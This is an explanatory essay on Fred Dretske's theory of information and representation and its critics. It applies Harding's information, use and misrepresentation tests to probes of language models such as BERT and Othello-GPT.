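# Dretske's theory of representation and what neural network features represent

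## Information, and why carrying it is not enough to represent

Fred Dretske was an American philosopher who tried to explain how a physical state inside an animal or an instrument can be about something outside it, and how such a state can misrepresent that thing. Researchers who study the internal workings of neural networks face the same problem. They can train a small classifier, called a probe, to sort words into nouns and non-nouns using only the numbers that a language model computes while processing a sentence. When a probe succeeds, many researchers write as if the network represents nouns. Whether they are right depends on what it means to represent something. Dretske's account of representation begins with a theory of information, which he set out in his 1981 book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*.

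A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a long list of numbers, called an activation vector, for each token. Each layer adds to the vectors from the previous layer, and the model turns the final vectors into its output, usually a prediction of the next token.

Interpreting these numbers one at a time often fails, because a single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for patterns across the whole vector. The usual pattern is a direction, which is a fixed set of weights, one for each number. The weighted sum of the numbers is high when the input has some property and low when it doesn't. A feature is a direction or other pattern that researchers have matched with a property in this way. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues,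 2026), a survey of the field, uses the word only if the pattern also makes a causal difference to what the model does in connection with the property.

To build a probe for nouns, a researcher takes sentences whose words are labeled by part of speech, runs them through the model and stores the activation vectors from one layer. She then trains a classifier to predict the labels from the vectors, without changing the model, and tests it on held-out sentences. The simplest probes are linear, meaning they compute a weighted sum of a vector's entries, so a successful one gives a direction that is a candidate feature.

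A good score shows that this probe can recover the part of speech from these vectors. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, gives several reasons not to conclude much more. Probes recover a significant amount even from networks with random weights. Belinkov, with Ravichander and Hovy, also trained models on data in which every example had the same value of some linguistic property. The property was therefore useless for the task, but a probe could still learn to predict it. And because the researcher trains the probe after the model is finished, its success doesn't show whether any later layer uses the property. The score does support the weaker claim that the vectors carry information about nouns. Dretske defined precisely what it means to carry information about something.

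### The 1981 definition

Dretske started from the mathematical theory of communication, which Claude Shannon published in 1948. That theory measures amounts. A throw of a fair die reduces six equally likely possibilities to one and so generates log₂ 6, or about 2.6, bits. For engineers the interesting quantities are averages over everything a channel might transmit. But Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, points out that nobody can average the news that his grandmother has had a stroke with the news that his daughter is getting married. He wanted to know what a single signal carries, and he kept from Shannon only the conditional probabilities:

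A signal *r* carries the information that *s* is *F* if and only if the probability that *s* is *F* is 1 given *r* and *k*, but less than 1 given *k* alone.

Here *k* stands for what the receiver already knows about the possibilities. A car's fuel gauge carries the information that there is some fuel left if, given the reading, the probability that there is some left is 1. The definition also requires that this probability be less than 1 given *k* alone, so the reading does not carry that information to a driver who has just watched the tank being filled. Background knowledge can also increase the information a signal carries. A chess player may know that an opponent's knight is on one of two squares, because the opponent's other pieces occupy the rest of the squares it could have reached. For that player, a message that the knight is not on one of the two carries the information that it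 is on the other. Often no receiver with knowledge is involved, and *k* can be omitted. The discharge of a cell in the retina carried the information that a photon had arrived even before anyone knew about photons.

Dretske required a probability of 1 because, with a lower threshold, a signal could carry the information that *s* is *F* and the information that *s* is *G* without carrying the information that it is both, which he found unacceptable. Suppose the threshold were 0.9, and a signal made it 0.91 probable that *s* is *F* and 0.91 probable that *s* is *G*. Each condition then has a 0.09 chance of failing. If the two never fail together, there is a 0.18 chance that one of them fails, so the probability that *s* is both *F* and *G* is only 0.82, which is below the threshold.

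Chains of signals raise a similar problem. According to Dretske's xerox principle, if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A, just as a good photocopy of a good photocopy loses nothing. If each link has a probability of 0.91, A never occurs without B, and C bears on A only through B, then the probability of A given C is 0.91 × 0.91, or about 0.83. The chain therefore fails the 0.9 test even though each link passes it. After ten such links, the probability is 0.39. If every link has a probability of 1, so does a chain of any length.

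Dretske's remaining reason comes from the theory of knowledge, the main subject of his book. Suppose someone draws a ball from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones. You cannot know that the ball is red merely from the make-up of the bag. If information is what it takes to know, then a probability of 0.94 does not give you the information that the ball is red, and no threshold between 0.94 and 1 seems natural.

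### Suppes's objection

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* printed the précis with commentaries from other scholars, and one of the sharpest was *Probability and information*, by Patrick Suppes, a philosopher of science at Stanford. Suppes argues that people constantly give and receive information that falls short of certainty: a lawyer's office has information about his travel plans without knowing exactly where he is. A Geiger counter misses some particles and registers some that are not there, yet it would be absurd to say that the experiment conveyed no information. Physicists have had a theory of errors since the eighteenth century because some errors cannot be removed. Suppes accepts the arithmetic in both arithmetical arguments but denies that it is a problem. He agrees that copying loses information, but writes, "We expect it, we plan for it, we allow for it." He also agrees that a conclusion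 that rests on many uncertain premises is more doubtful than any one of them.

Dretske never gave up the requirement that the probability be 1. His later paper in *Epistemology and Information* discusses a case much like those of Suppes. An employer receives a memo naming Herman as the person chosen for an unpleasant job, and the memo makes it 99 per cent probable that Herman was chosen. It seems that she can now know it was Herman, since otherwise hardly anyone would know anything. Yet someone who draws a ball from 99 black ones and one white one does not know before looking that it is black. Dretske favours resolving this by reconsidering how people calculate probabilities, which they always do relative to circumstances they hold fixed. If a meter has new batteries and they work, the small chance that new batteries are defective does not count against its readings. In the précis, Dretske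 calls such circumstances channel conditions and compares ignoring them to ignoring dust and air molecules when calling a refrigerator empty.

This deals with dead batteries and weak springs, but it does little for the Geiger counter, which makes errors even when it is working properly. Scarantino gives a more everyday example in *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker*. Children who ring a doorbell and run away lower the probability that there is a visitor when the bell rings, even though the bell works properly. Scarantino considers this strictness the most damaging fault in Dretske's definition. On his own account, a signal carries information about a condition whenever it changes the probability of that condition relative to some background data, regardless of how probable the condition then becomes.

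The looser notion of information is more convenient for probes. Probes make mistakes, though some of these may come from the probe itself rather than from anything missing in the vectors. Their scores estimate mutual information, a statistical quantity that comes in degrees. So Suppes seems to have been right about how scientists use the word "information", but it is less clear whether his correction helps explain representation.

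### Lawful dependence and nested information

A probability of 1 is not enough for Dretske if it only summarises what has happened so far. Suppose that, by coincidence, A dials B's number whenever C dials D's. D's phone then rings whenever A is calling B, but its ringing carries no information about A, because A's dialling does not affect it. Similarly, a thermometer reading 72°F carries the information that its own room is at 72°F, but not that the room next door is, even if both are. The reading would be different if its own room were at another temperature, but the temperature next door could change without affecting it. Scarantino notes that Dretske later relaxed the demand for a law. By 1988 Dretske required only that something, lawful or not, explain why the correlation persists.

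This requirement is a problem for probing because a probe learns from correlations in a sample. Barez and colleagues mention that a word's frequency correlates with its part of speech. A probe for part of speech might therefore succeed by tracking word frequency, and it would fail on text where that correlation did not hold.

A signal that genuinely depends on one condition usually carries information about others too. Anything that carries the information that a figure is a square also carries the information that it is a rectangle, that it is not a circle, and that it is a circle or a square. A sound that carries the information that the doorbell is ringing also carries the information that someone is pressing the button, if the wiring works. Dretske describes the additional information as nested in the first piece. He saw no difficulty here for a theory of information, but it is a difficulty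 for a theory of belief, because believing that the bell is ringing is different from believing that someone is pressing the button.

The excess is extreme for activation vectors. If different sentences always produce different vectors at some layer, then by the definition those vectors carry information about every property that a sentence's wording determines. That may include which words are nouns, but it also includes how many times the letter *e* occurs and whether the third word comes before the fourth in the alphabet. Hardly anyone would say that the network represents all of this.

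### Error and the learning period

A worse difficulty is that information, as Dretske defines it, cannot be false. If a signal carries the information that *s* is *F*, then *s* is *F*. Dretske says false information is no more a kind of information than a decoy duck is a kind of duck. But beliefs are often false, and a belief's content, which is what the believer takes to be so, is the same whether or not the belief is true. If a state's content were simply the information it carries, the state could never misrepresent, that is, represent something as being so when it is not.

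Dretske's strict notion of information makes error impossible, and Scarantino's looser notion does not solve this problem. Suppose a doorbell's ringing raises the probability of a visitor from 0.1 to 0.7. If it rings and there is no visitor, that is not an error, because a probability of 0.7 means there will be no visitor three times in ten.

Dretske knew he needed something more, and his 1981 book contains a first attempt. A patch of blue ink on a map means that there is water at a certain place, even if the mapmaker blundered and there is none. It has this meaning because people have given blue ink on maps the job of carrying that information, and a particular patch can fail at the job. Nobody assigns jobs to brain structures by convention, so Dretske proposed that they acquire them through learning. A teacher shows a child birds and other things and corrects the child's answers. In time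 the child develops an internal structure that responds to the information that something is a bird (Dretske was content to call how this happens a miracle). From then on the structure means *bird*. If the child later sees an airplane and says "bird", the structure has occurred without carrying the information it developed to carry, and the child has a false belief.

The same proposal narrows down nested information. All water contains oxygen atoms, so every sample that a child learns to call water also carries the information that oxygen atoms are present. According to Dretske, the child still does not acquire the concept of oxygen atoms, because a concept's content depends on the properties that actually produce the child's response. One can test this by offering the child rust or air, which also contain oxygen atoms but which the child does not call water.

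Most philosophers who have examined the learning account think it fails, for reasons that go back to a 1984 article by Jerry Fodor. Learning has no clear end. Children use a word both correctly and incorrectly for a long time, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Causal Theories of Mental Content* finds no principled point at which learning stops and mere use begins. This is less of a problem for a neural network, because its makers stop changing its weights on a known date. But its predictions are still far from perfect on that date, and imperfection during learning is a problem in itself. In *Covariance II* and the next chapter of his book *Meaning and Mental Representation*, Robert Cummins observes that creatures seem to learn to identify things without ever becoming infallible. One could count something as learning only if the learner becomes infallible, but there may be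 no such cases. Cummins adds that the account does not cover innate representations.

Fodor's other argument is more serious, since it would apply even if training ended on a definite day and the pupil had made no mistakes until then. Suppose a pupil learns to respond to dogs with some internal state and, the day after her training ends, responds with that state to a fox. She seems to have mistaken a fox for a dog, but she would have responded the same way if the fox had appeared during training. Her training therefore fits the content *dog or fox* just as well as the content *dog*, and if the content is *dog or fox*, she has made no mistake. Replying that the teacher meant dogs makes the content of the pupil's thought depend on the content of the teacher's, and content is what the theory is supposed to explain.

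Dretske could reply that the absence of foxes was a channel condition, one of the fixed circumstances of the training, and that within those circumstances the state did carry the information that a dog was present. But he admits in his précis that there is a "certain arbitrary or pragmatic element" in what counts as a channel condition. If someone has to decide whether the absence of foxes counts, then that decision, rather than the information carried during her training, settles what the pupil's state means.

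The comparison with the map still holds despite these objections. A structure can have a job that it sometimes fails to do, and its content can depend on that job rather than on how well the structure performs it on a given occasion. The 1981 theory did not satisfactorily explain where such a job comes from when there is no mapmaker. In later work, Dretske called the job a function of indicating and tried to explain its origin.

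## Representation as the function of indicating

In the paper "Misrepresentation" (1986) and the book *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske made function central to his theory. A state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. Indicating replaced the earlier notion of carrying information. A state indicates a condition when, given certain background conditions, the state occurs only if the condition holds. This definition omits the receiver's knowledge, which was part of the 1981 definition, because knowledge is among the things Dretske wanted to explain. Indication, like information, cannot be false, but a representation can be, because a state can fail to indicate what it has the function of indicating.

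In *Building Belief*, Dretske's critic Stephen Stich (1990) gives a thermostat as an example. The strip of two metals inside it bends as the temperature changes, and the designer put it there to indicate the temperature. A person gave the strip its function, as with the blue ink on a map, and if the strip corrodes and sticks, it misrepresents the temperature.

Nobody designed the brain, so Dretske needed functions that do not depend on anyone's intentions. Biological organs seem to have such functions. The pineal gland's function is to secrete melatonin, even when damage prevents it from secreting any. A heart pumps blood and makes a noise, but only the pumping is its function. The usual explanation is that an organ's function is the effect that led natural selection to preserve organs of that kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*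 (2004), Dretske appears to have relied on this kind of analysis, and he extended it to learning. Philosophers call theories that base content on such functions teleosemantics.

If an internal state has the function of indicating food but occurs when there is no food, it has failed at its function and misrepresents. Dretske saw this possibility of error as more than a repair to the earlier theory. In a passage Egan quotes in *How to Think about Mental Content*, he wrote that a system's power to get things right amounts to "something approximating meaning" only if the system can also get them wrong.

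### The bacteria and the bar magnet

Dretske then looked for a simple organism that makes a mistake in this sense. Some ocean bacteria cannot survive in oxygen-rich water. They contain tiny magnets, called magnetosomes, that align them with the earth's magnetic field. In northern waters magnetic north slopes downwards, so bacteria that follow it reach the sediment on the ocean floor, where there is almost no oxygen. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up to the surface instead, where they die.

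The bacteria made a fatal error about where the oxygen is if their magnetosomes have the function of indicating the direction of oxygen-free sediment. But one could also say that the magnetosomes' function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, which leads to oxygen-free sediment where the bacteria normally live. In that case the magnetosomes worked correctly, since the field near the bar magnet did point upwards.

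The history of the species does not settle the matter. Natural selection favoured magnetosomes because they led bacteria to the sediment, but they did this only by following the field, so selection favoured following the field as well. Dretske concluded that the case was not a clear example of error. He could have said that bacteria don't represent anything, but the same problem arises for people. A person who sees a chair across the room also detects it by way of something nearer, the light that it reflects. The person's visual state represents a chair and not a pattern of light, and a theory of representation has to explain why.

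In the 1986 paper, Dretske tried to solve this by making the organism more complicated. Richardson (1996), in *Meaning, Functions, and the Promise of Indicator Semantics*, goes through the argument in stages. In the example, a bacterium also has a light sensor, so bright light, a sign of surface water, sends it downwards too. Now neither the magnetic field nor the light is necessary for the internal state that controls its swimming. The two stimuli share a connection with oxygen, so the state seems to have the function of indicating oxygen.

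An opponent can answer that the state indicates a disjunction, that either the field points this way or the light is bright. Dretske replied by adding learning. Suppose a creature can learn that a new stimulus goes with the danger, then another, with no fixed limit. The list of stimuli that produce the state keeps changing, so if the state means the same thing throughout, its meaning cannot be the list. Only the distant condition associated with all the stimuli stays the same.

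This argument is ingenious, but it assumes that the state's meaning stays the same as the creature learns new signs. If the creature knows three signs of danger on Monday and a fourth by Friday, an opponent can say that its state meant "one of these three" on Monday and "one of these four" on Friday. Richardson defends the assumption by pointing out that a person who has learned the word "cow" goes on using it for the same thing. That is true of "cow", but it is the kind of fact about content that the theory is supposed to explain.

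Like the 1981 account, this one has no room for innate representations, although some psychologists think a few basic concepts are innate. By 1988 Dretske seems to have no longer required learning for all determinate content, but he still required it for content that explains behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this leaves him without an account of how innate perceptual states come to represent distant things.

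### How learning gives a state a function

In *Explaining Behavior*, Dretske wanted to show that what a belief is about makes a difference to what the believer does. The difficulty is that when someone raises an arm to switch on a computer, a complete account of the nerves and muscles would seem to explain why the arm went up, so it is unclear what is left for the person's beliefs to explain. Dretske's account of how states acquire functions is part of his answer.

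Stich's example of a rat in a Skinner box, a cage in which an animal can earn food by pressing a bar, illustrates the process. When the experimenter closes a switch, a light comes on and the bar begins to deliver food. The rat has a perceptual state C that indicates F, the light's being on. At first C has no particular effect on the rat's paws. But sometimes the rat happens to press the bar while the light is on, and food arrives. After enough of these rewards, C causes the movement M, pressing the bar. Dretske says that learning has recruited C as a cause of M. Learning did so because C indicates F. If C had occurred at random, pressing the bar when C occurred would seldom have produced food. Through this recruitment, C acquires the function of indicating F, and from then on it represents that the light is on. If a fault in the rat's visual system later produces C in the dark, the rat presses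 the bar because it misrepresents the light as being on.

A state in the rat represents what it indicates only if it gained control of a movement because it indicated that thing. Most of the rat's states that indicate something don't meet this condition, so they represent nothing. Dretske identifies desire with the rat's tendency to form such links between states and movements when a movement brings a certain reward.

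Dretske's answer to the problem about reasons depends on a distinction between two kinds of cause. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, illustrates it with the thermostat in his house, which turns on the heater when the temperature falls below 68°F. The fall in temperature is the triggering cause, which explains why the heater came on at that moment. The structuring cause is the work of the person who did the wiring, and it explains why the thermostat turns on the heater rather than the washing machine.

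For Dretske, a piece of behaviour is the process of an internal state C causing a movement M, rather than M itself. Whatever produces C on a particular occasion triggers the process, and a neuroscientist can trace the route from C to the muscles without mentioning lights or food. But this doesn't explain why C is connected to the muscles that press the bar. C is connected to them because it indicated F while the rat was learning. That fact also gives C its content, so content and physiology do not compete, because they help answer different questions.

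Ludwig thinks that this cannot work, because C acquires the function of indicating F only by being recruited, and by then it already causes M. So C came to cause M because it indicated F beforehand, not because it represented F. Dretske's defenders can say that mentioning the content is a way of pointing to that earlier fact. Ludwig replies that we might as well mention the earlier fact directly. This seems right as a criticism of the claim that content itself plays a causal role. Dretske can still make the weaker but useful claim that a state's content and its effect on behaviour have a common source.

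A rat pressing a bar is also a very favourable example. If you believe that somebody has insulted you, you might hit him, plan his downfall or do nothing, depending on your other beliefs and desires. The belief was not recruited to cause any single movement M. One could say that learning recruits a state for a flexible role in combination with other states, but Ludwig points out that simple reinforcement then no longer models how this happens. Lockery and Stich (1989) similarly conclude in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation* that the account fits what physiologists know about conditioning but misses necessary features of human representation.

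### Strict or loose indication

Even for the rat, the account depends on how reliable C must be to indicate F. Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, argues that Dretske's combination of correlation and function does not produce representation. Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, draws on that work to pose a dilemma for Dretske.

Suppose first that indication is strict, so that C never occurs without F during learning. Content then seems fairly definite, since few interesting conditions are perfectly correlated with a given state. But error is then possible only after learning, as in the 1981 account. The same objections apply, namely that creatures make mistakes while they learn and that learning has no clear end. Animals also often rely on cues that are just good enough, in noisy and sometimes deceptive surroundings.

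If indication instead requires only that C make F likely, mistakes during learning are no problem, but C indicates too many things. In Buckner's example, a bird has a state that makes it snap at things. While the bird was learning, this state was correlated to different degrees with houseflies, flies, prey and small, dark, moving specks, all of which were also correlated with being fed. Reinforcement responds only to how well stimuli predict rewards, so it doesn't select one of the four as the content.

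Picking the best correlation would not help, as an invented example shows. Suppose the state occurred 100 times, and a speck was present 95 of those times, prey 80, a fly 75 and a housefly 50. If the content is the condition with the highest probability, the state means that there is a speck, and the bird was wrong 5 times. But "a speck or a passing shadow" would do at least as well, because a disjunction is never less probable than either of its parts. This rule therefore lets us keep broadening the content until the bird is never wrong. If the content is instead the condition that made snapping worthwhile, it is prey, and the bird was wrong 20 times. The correlations alone do not favour one rule over the other. Sober, Shapiro and Roche, in *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning*, are more optimistic about loose correlation, and identify circumstances in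 which natural selection would favour a belief with the content X over one with the content X or Y. But their argument relies on how much acting on each belief would help or harm the organism, as well as on the correlations.

Buckner thinks that Dretske moved towards the loose reading in his later work, but Dretske's published reply to Stich suggests otherwise. Stich had asked about a bird that learns to avoid monarch butterflies, which taste foul, in a region that also contains viceroys, a harmless species that looks the same. Only monarchs live at one end of the region, and viceroys become more common towards the other. Where there are no viceroys, the bird's state indicates monarchs, and where there are many, it indicates only that there is a monarch or a viceroy. Stich could find no principled point at which what the state indicates changes. According to Richardson, Dretske answered that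 indication requires perfect reliability, so the bird has a monarch indicator only where the chance of meeting a viceroy is zero.

Oddly, this strictness implies that a bird that learned in a place with one viceroy among 100,000 butterflies makes no mistake when it avoids that viceroy, because the bird's state never meant "monarch". Richardson adds that the wind could blow a viceroy into any place, so Dretske must have meant that the chance of this only has to be small enough to neglect. That raises Stich's question of how small the chance must be. Dretske admitted that he had no principled answer, and said that the problem arises all over philosophy.

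The strict reading may not yield definite content, though Buckner allows that it does. In the rat's box, C is perfectly correlated with the light, but also with the position of the experimenter's switch and with the fact that pressing the bar will produce food. Stich asks which of these C has the function of indicating, and notes that Dretske offers no analysis of functions that would answer the question. The most natural way to extend Dretske's account suggests that C's content is that pressing the bar will now produce food. Learning connected C to pressing the bar because pressing produced food when C occurred, and a buzzer would have served as well as a light. Whatever the rat's senses respond to, the movement succeeds only if pressing the bar produces food.

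### What the user of a signal needs

The American philosopher Ruth Millikan built her theory on this idea, beginning with a 1984 book. She holds that a representation stands between a producer, which makes it, and a consumer, which responds to it, and that evolution or learning has adapted them to each other. When a beaver notices danger, it slaps the water with its tail, and other beavers dive. The first beaver is the producer and the others are the consumers. Inside a single animal, the producer and consumer are parts of its nervous system. In a frog, the visual system produces a signal when something small, dark and moving passes by, and the system that controls the tongue responds to it.

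To find a signal's content, one asks what its consumer is for and then looks at past occasions when consumers of that type succeeded in a way that helped them survive or spread. The content is the condition the signal had to correspond to in order to explain that success. Diving helped beavers when there was danger nearby and otherwise wasted energy, so a splash means that there is danger at that place and time. David Papineau, who developed a related theory, applies the same reasoning in his chapter *Teleosemantics* to monkeys that climb trees at one alarm call and look up at another. He takes each call to be true in the circumstances where the response helps the monkeys survive.

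Consumers can also respond to signals in finer detail. A honeybee that has found nectar dances for the other bees, and the direction and length of one part of the dance vary with the nectar's direction and distance. Because the other bees fly accordingly, each version of the dance has its own content, and the theory covers every version with one rule.

Millikan does not require perfect correlation at any time, even during learning or evolution. A splash can mean danger even if many splashes are false alarms, as long as splashes have corresponded to danger often enough to make diving worthwhile. She therefore avoids the choice between strict and loose indication, and she does not have to list the circumstances in which a signal is reliable. Her theory also deals with the problem that led Dretske to require learning. Light reflected from a fly does not feed a frog, so the signal to the tongue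 is about food and not light, even if the frog has never learned anything. The bacteria's swimming mechanism needs the magnets to point towards water with little oxygen, so it counts as an error when they fail to do so near the bar magnet.

To benefit from catching a fly, a frog also needs normal gravity and an uninfected fly, but it would be absurd if its signal meant that there is an uninfected fly here and that gravity is normal. Gravity can be excluded because it is present whether or not the signal occurs. Infection is harder to exclude because it varies from fly to fly. Millikan replies that the frog's eyes receive no information about infection, so its visual system cannot have the function of producing a signal that corresponds to the absence of infection. This is plausible, but it makes content depend partly on the signal's producer, when the theory seemed to determine content by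 looking at the consumer. It also raises the question of whether the frog's eyes receive information about food as such.

Karen Neander, another defender of teleosemantics, held that a perceptual state represents what the perceptual system has the function of responding to, and that a system can have that function only if it is causally sensitive to that thing. A frog's visual system responds to size, darkness and movement but not to nutritional value, so its signal means that there is something small, dark and moving. On this theory, a healthy frog that snaps at an inedible speck has seen it correctly, even though it gets no food. But a frog with a certain kind of brain damage does misrepresent when it tries to catch the experimenter's hand. By the same reasoning, the bacteria would not be in error near the bar magnet, because their magnets are sensitive to magnetic fields and not to oxygen.

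Paul Pietroski illustrates this disagreement with an invented species, the kimu. The kimu were colour-blind until a mutation gave some of them a brain state that occurs in response to red. They enjoy the state, so they climb a hill each morning to see the sunrise. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only for that reason. On Millikan's theory, the state means that there are no snorf here. But a kimu may never have seen a snorf, and it will eagerly join a crowd of snorf if someone plants a red flag among them. Pietroski concludes that the state represents red. Millikan accepts that her theory implies otherwise, but replies that a state need not represent what causes it.

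Neander supports her view by arguing that vision scientists explain vision as a process that first represents surface features, such as shape and movement, and only later anything more useful. Carolyn Price defends Millikan's reading by arguing that avoiding snorf is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing red. They may be describing different things, since Neander wants to explain how an animal detects something and Price wants to explain why its behaviour makes sense.

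These cases all illustrate a more general problem called indeterminacy, which is that a state's history can fit several contents equally well. Daniel Dennett regards this as harmless in simple creatures. More recently, Bergman has argued that the frog's signal is indeterminate only in the mild way that vague words are, and that there are good reasons to think human beliefs are not affected. If Dennett and Bergman are right, there may be no fact about whether the bacteria near the bar magnet misrepresent anything, even though we can explain why they die.

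## Harding's three tests for representation in a language model

Philosophers wrote teleosemantic theories mostly with animals in mind, and an animal's internal states are hard to record and harder to alter. With a neural network, researchers can record every activation vector, change any number in it and run the same input again. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), the philosopher Jacqueline Harding used this access to turn some widely accepted conditions on representation into experiments.

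Harding cuts the network in two at some layer. The layers below the cut turn an input into an activation vector, and the downstream system, which is everything above the cut, turns the vector into the output. She suggests that the vectors at the cut represent a property, such as part of speech, if they meet three criteria:

1. Information: the vectors carry information about the property.
2. Use: the network uses this information to perform its task.
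3. Misrepresentation: a vector could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property for some input.

Harding calls the criteria building blocks for a theory of representation and does not claim that they are necessary and sufficient. She admits that they do little to settle which of several candidate contents a vector has. She wants defenders of different theories, including followers of Millikan and of Neander, to be able to adapt them. She illustrates them with Nicholas Shea's theory. For Shea, a component represents a condition when its correlation with that condition helps explain how the system performs a task function, a robust behaviour that selection or learning has stabilised. Harding replaces the task function with a task the researcher stipulates, consisting of a set of inputs and a measure of how good each output is. On her account, vectors therefore represent a property only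 relative to a task.

### What a probe's score guarantees

For the Information test, a researcher trains a probe and checks its loss on inputs it has not seen. The probe gives each possible label a probability, and its cross-entropy loss on one word is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the true label. A confident right answer costs little and a confident wrong answer costs a lot. The quantity of interest is the mutual information between the label *Z* and the vector *h*:

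I(*Z*; *h*) = H(*Z*) − H(*Z* | *h*)

H(*Z*) is the uncertainty about the label before the vector is known, and H(*Z* | *h*) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. No probe can have an expected loss below H(*Z* | *h*), because it can't extract more information than the vectors contain. The mutual information is therefore at least H(*Z*) minus the probe's expected loss. Suppose half the words are nouns, so that H(*Z*) is 1 bit, and the probe's loss is 0.2 bits, which is roughly what it would get by always giving the true label a probability of 0.87. The vectors then carry at least 0.8 bits about whether a word is a noun. If only one word in ten were a noun, H(*Z*) would be 0.47 bits, and the same loss would give a lower bound of only 0.27 bits. A poor probe gives a low bound even when the vectors carry more information, which a better probe might extract.

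Dretske would not have accepted this as an account of what a signal carries, because he required a probability of 1 and denied that content can be averaged. Mutual information is an average, and it can be high even if the probe gets one noun in twenty wrong. Harding agrees that it makes no sense to ask how much mutual information a single vector has, so she instead measures how certain a given probe is about that vector's label, whether or not the probe is right. If a probe gives "verb" a probability of 0.9 for a word that is really a noun, the vector still bears a lot of information about part of speech relative to that probe. But in Dretske's sense it does not carry the information that the word is a verb, because the word is a noun.

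Dretske also required the correlation to be more than a coincidence. Shea has a similar requirement, and Harding argues that a probe's success on unseen inputs shows that it is met. This seems too generous when the unseen inputs come from the same collection as the training inputs, since the same coincidence may hold throughout the collection. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, describes an experiment in which Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on vectors from the language model LLaMA to tell true statements from false ones. The probes did well until the researchers tried them on negated versions of the statements, where some scored below chance.

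### Whether the network uses the information

Nearly every property of a sentence's wording could pass the Information test at some layer. The Use test is meant to exclude properties that make no difference to what the network does. The obvious way to check this is to remove the information and see whether the output gets worse, but nobody knows in what form the downstream system uses the information. Harding therefore lets probes stand in for the downstream system. Since not every successful probe is a plausible stand-in, she suggests, as defeasible constraints, that the probes should be linear and no larger than their success requires.

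She then defines an *ablate* intervention by its effect on these probes. Changing the vector must make every plausible probe for the property predict the label with less confidence. Under what she calls the control condition, probes for all other properties must give nearly the same predictions as before. If the output then gets worse in the expected way, the network was using the information.

The words "in the expected way" restrict which changes in output count as evidence. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99 per cent of the time and "are" 1 per cent. If the model uses information about whether the subject is singular, ablating that information should bring each verb to about 50 per cent. A switch from "is" to "was" might also count as a worse output, but it would not be evidence about singular and plural. The control condition is needed because an edit aimed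 at singular and plural might also scramble what the vector carries about which noun is the subject, and the verb would then go wrong for that reason.

No experiment can fully meet these conditions, because nobody can train every plausible probe or control for every other property. Harding treats them as an ideal that experiments can approach, so the evidence for a representation comes in degrees. If two properties are so closely correlated that no edit changes one without the other, she allows that there may be no fact about which one the vectors represent.

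Iterative null-space projection, a common method for removing information, shows how hard Harding's conditions are to meet. A researcher trains a linear probe, removes from each vector the part that the probe responds to, and repeats this with new probes until linear probes fail. Harding argues that this removes too little, because a nonlinear probe can sometimes still recover the property, so a downstream system that reads the vectors nonlinearly could too. It also removes too much, because the deleted directions may overlap with directions that carry other properties, which would break the control condition. The method also makes the probes completely uncertain, although Harding's test only requires them to become less certain, which a smaller edit could achieve with less damage.

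### The sentence about waltzes

Harding illustrates error with an imaginary example involving BERT, a language model from 2018, after further training to classify sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. Suppose BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it misrepresented "waltzes" as a verb. If the researcher is right, BERT's vectors carry information about part of speech in general, and the downstream system has processed the vector for "waltzes" as if it belonged to a verb. A network whose vectors carried no information about part of speech could not make this kind of error.

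To test this, the researcher applies a *correct* intervention, which moves the plausible probes towards the true label and again leaves probes for other properties nearly unchanged. In an invented example, the probes at first give "noun" a probability of 0.1, and the intervention raises it to 0.8. If the probability of "grammatical" then rises from 0.3 to 0.7 when the downstream system finishes processing, the vector misrepresented "waltzes". If it stays at 0.3, BERT's error may come from another layer or have another cause, or the probes may be poor stand-ins for the downstream system. A random edit of the same size would be a useful control. If it raised the probability of "grammatical" just as much, the result would have nothing to do with nouns.

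For Harding, the vector is wrong because it leads the downstream system to treat a noun as a verb, which is incorrect relative to the task. Dretske would instead ask whether training gave states of this kind control over the output because they indicated verbs. The two standards can give different answers. People often prompt a language model to do a task that nobody trained it for, and Harding's test still applies there. But a stipulated task resembles the mapmaker's convention about blue ink, and Dretske wanted functions that do not depend on anyone's intentions. Harding openly chooses a task-relative standard to avoid the question of whether a language model's states have meaning independently of human interpretation, because researchers need a way to test claims about representation whatever the answer is.

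### Othello-GPT

A small network trained on the board game Othello is a good case for trying out the three tests. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network, Othello-GPT, to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves in 20 million randomly generated games. The training data included neither the board nor the rules. The network's top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time. This rose only to 0.02 per cent when the researchers withheld from training every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, so memorised games cannot explain the network's accuracy.

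Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong more than 20 per cent of the time. Nonlinear probes were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time, compared with about 25 per cent on a network with random weights. But as Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, a powerful probe might recover the list of moves from the vectors and work out the board itself, using rules it learned during its own training.

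Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, largely removed this worry by labelling discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of by colour. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" was right 99.6 per cent of the time, while one for "black", "white" and "empty" reached only 75 per cent. A linear probe only computes a weighted sum, which could hardly work out all the changes of colour by itself, so Othello-GPT comfortably passes the Information test. If only linear probes count as plausible, the vectors represent whose disc is on a square, but if nonlinear probes count too, the tests alone no longer favour "mine" over "black".

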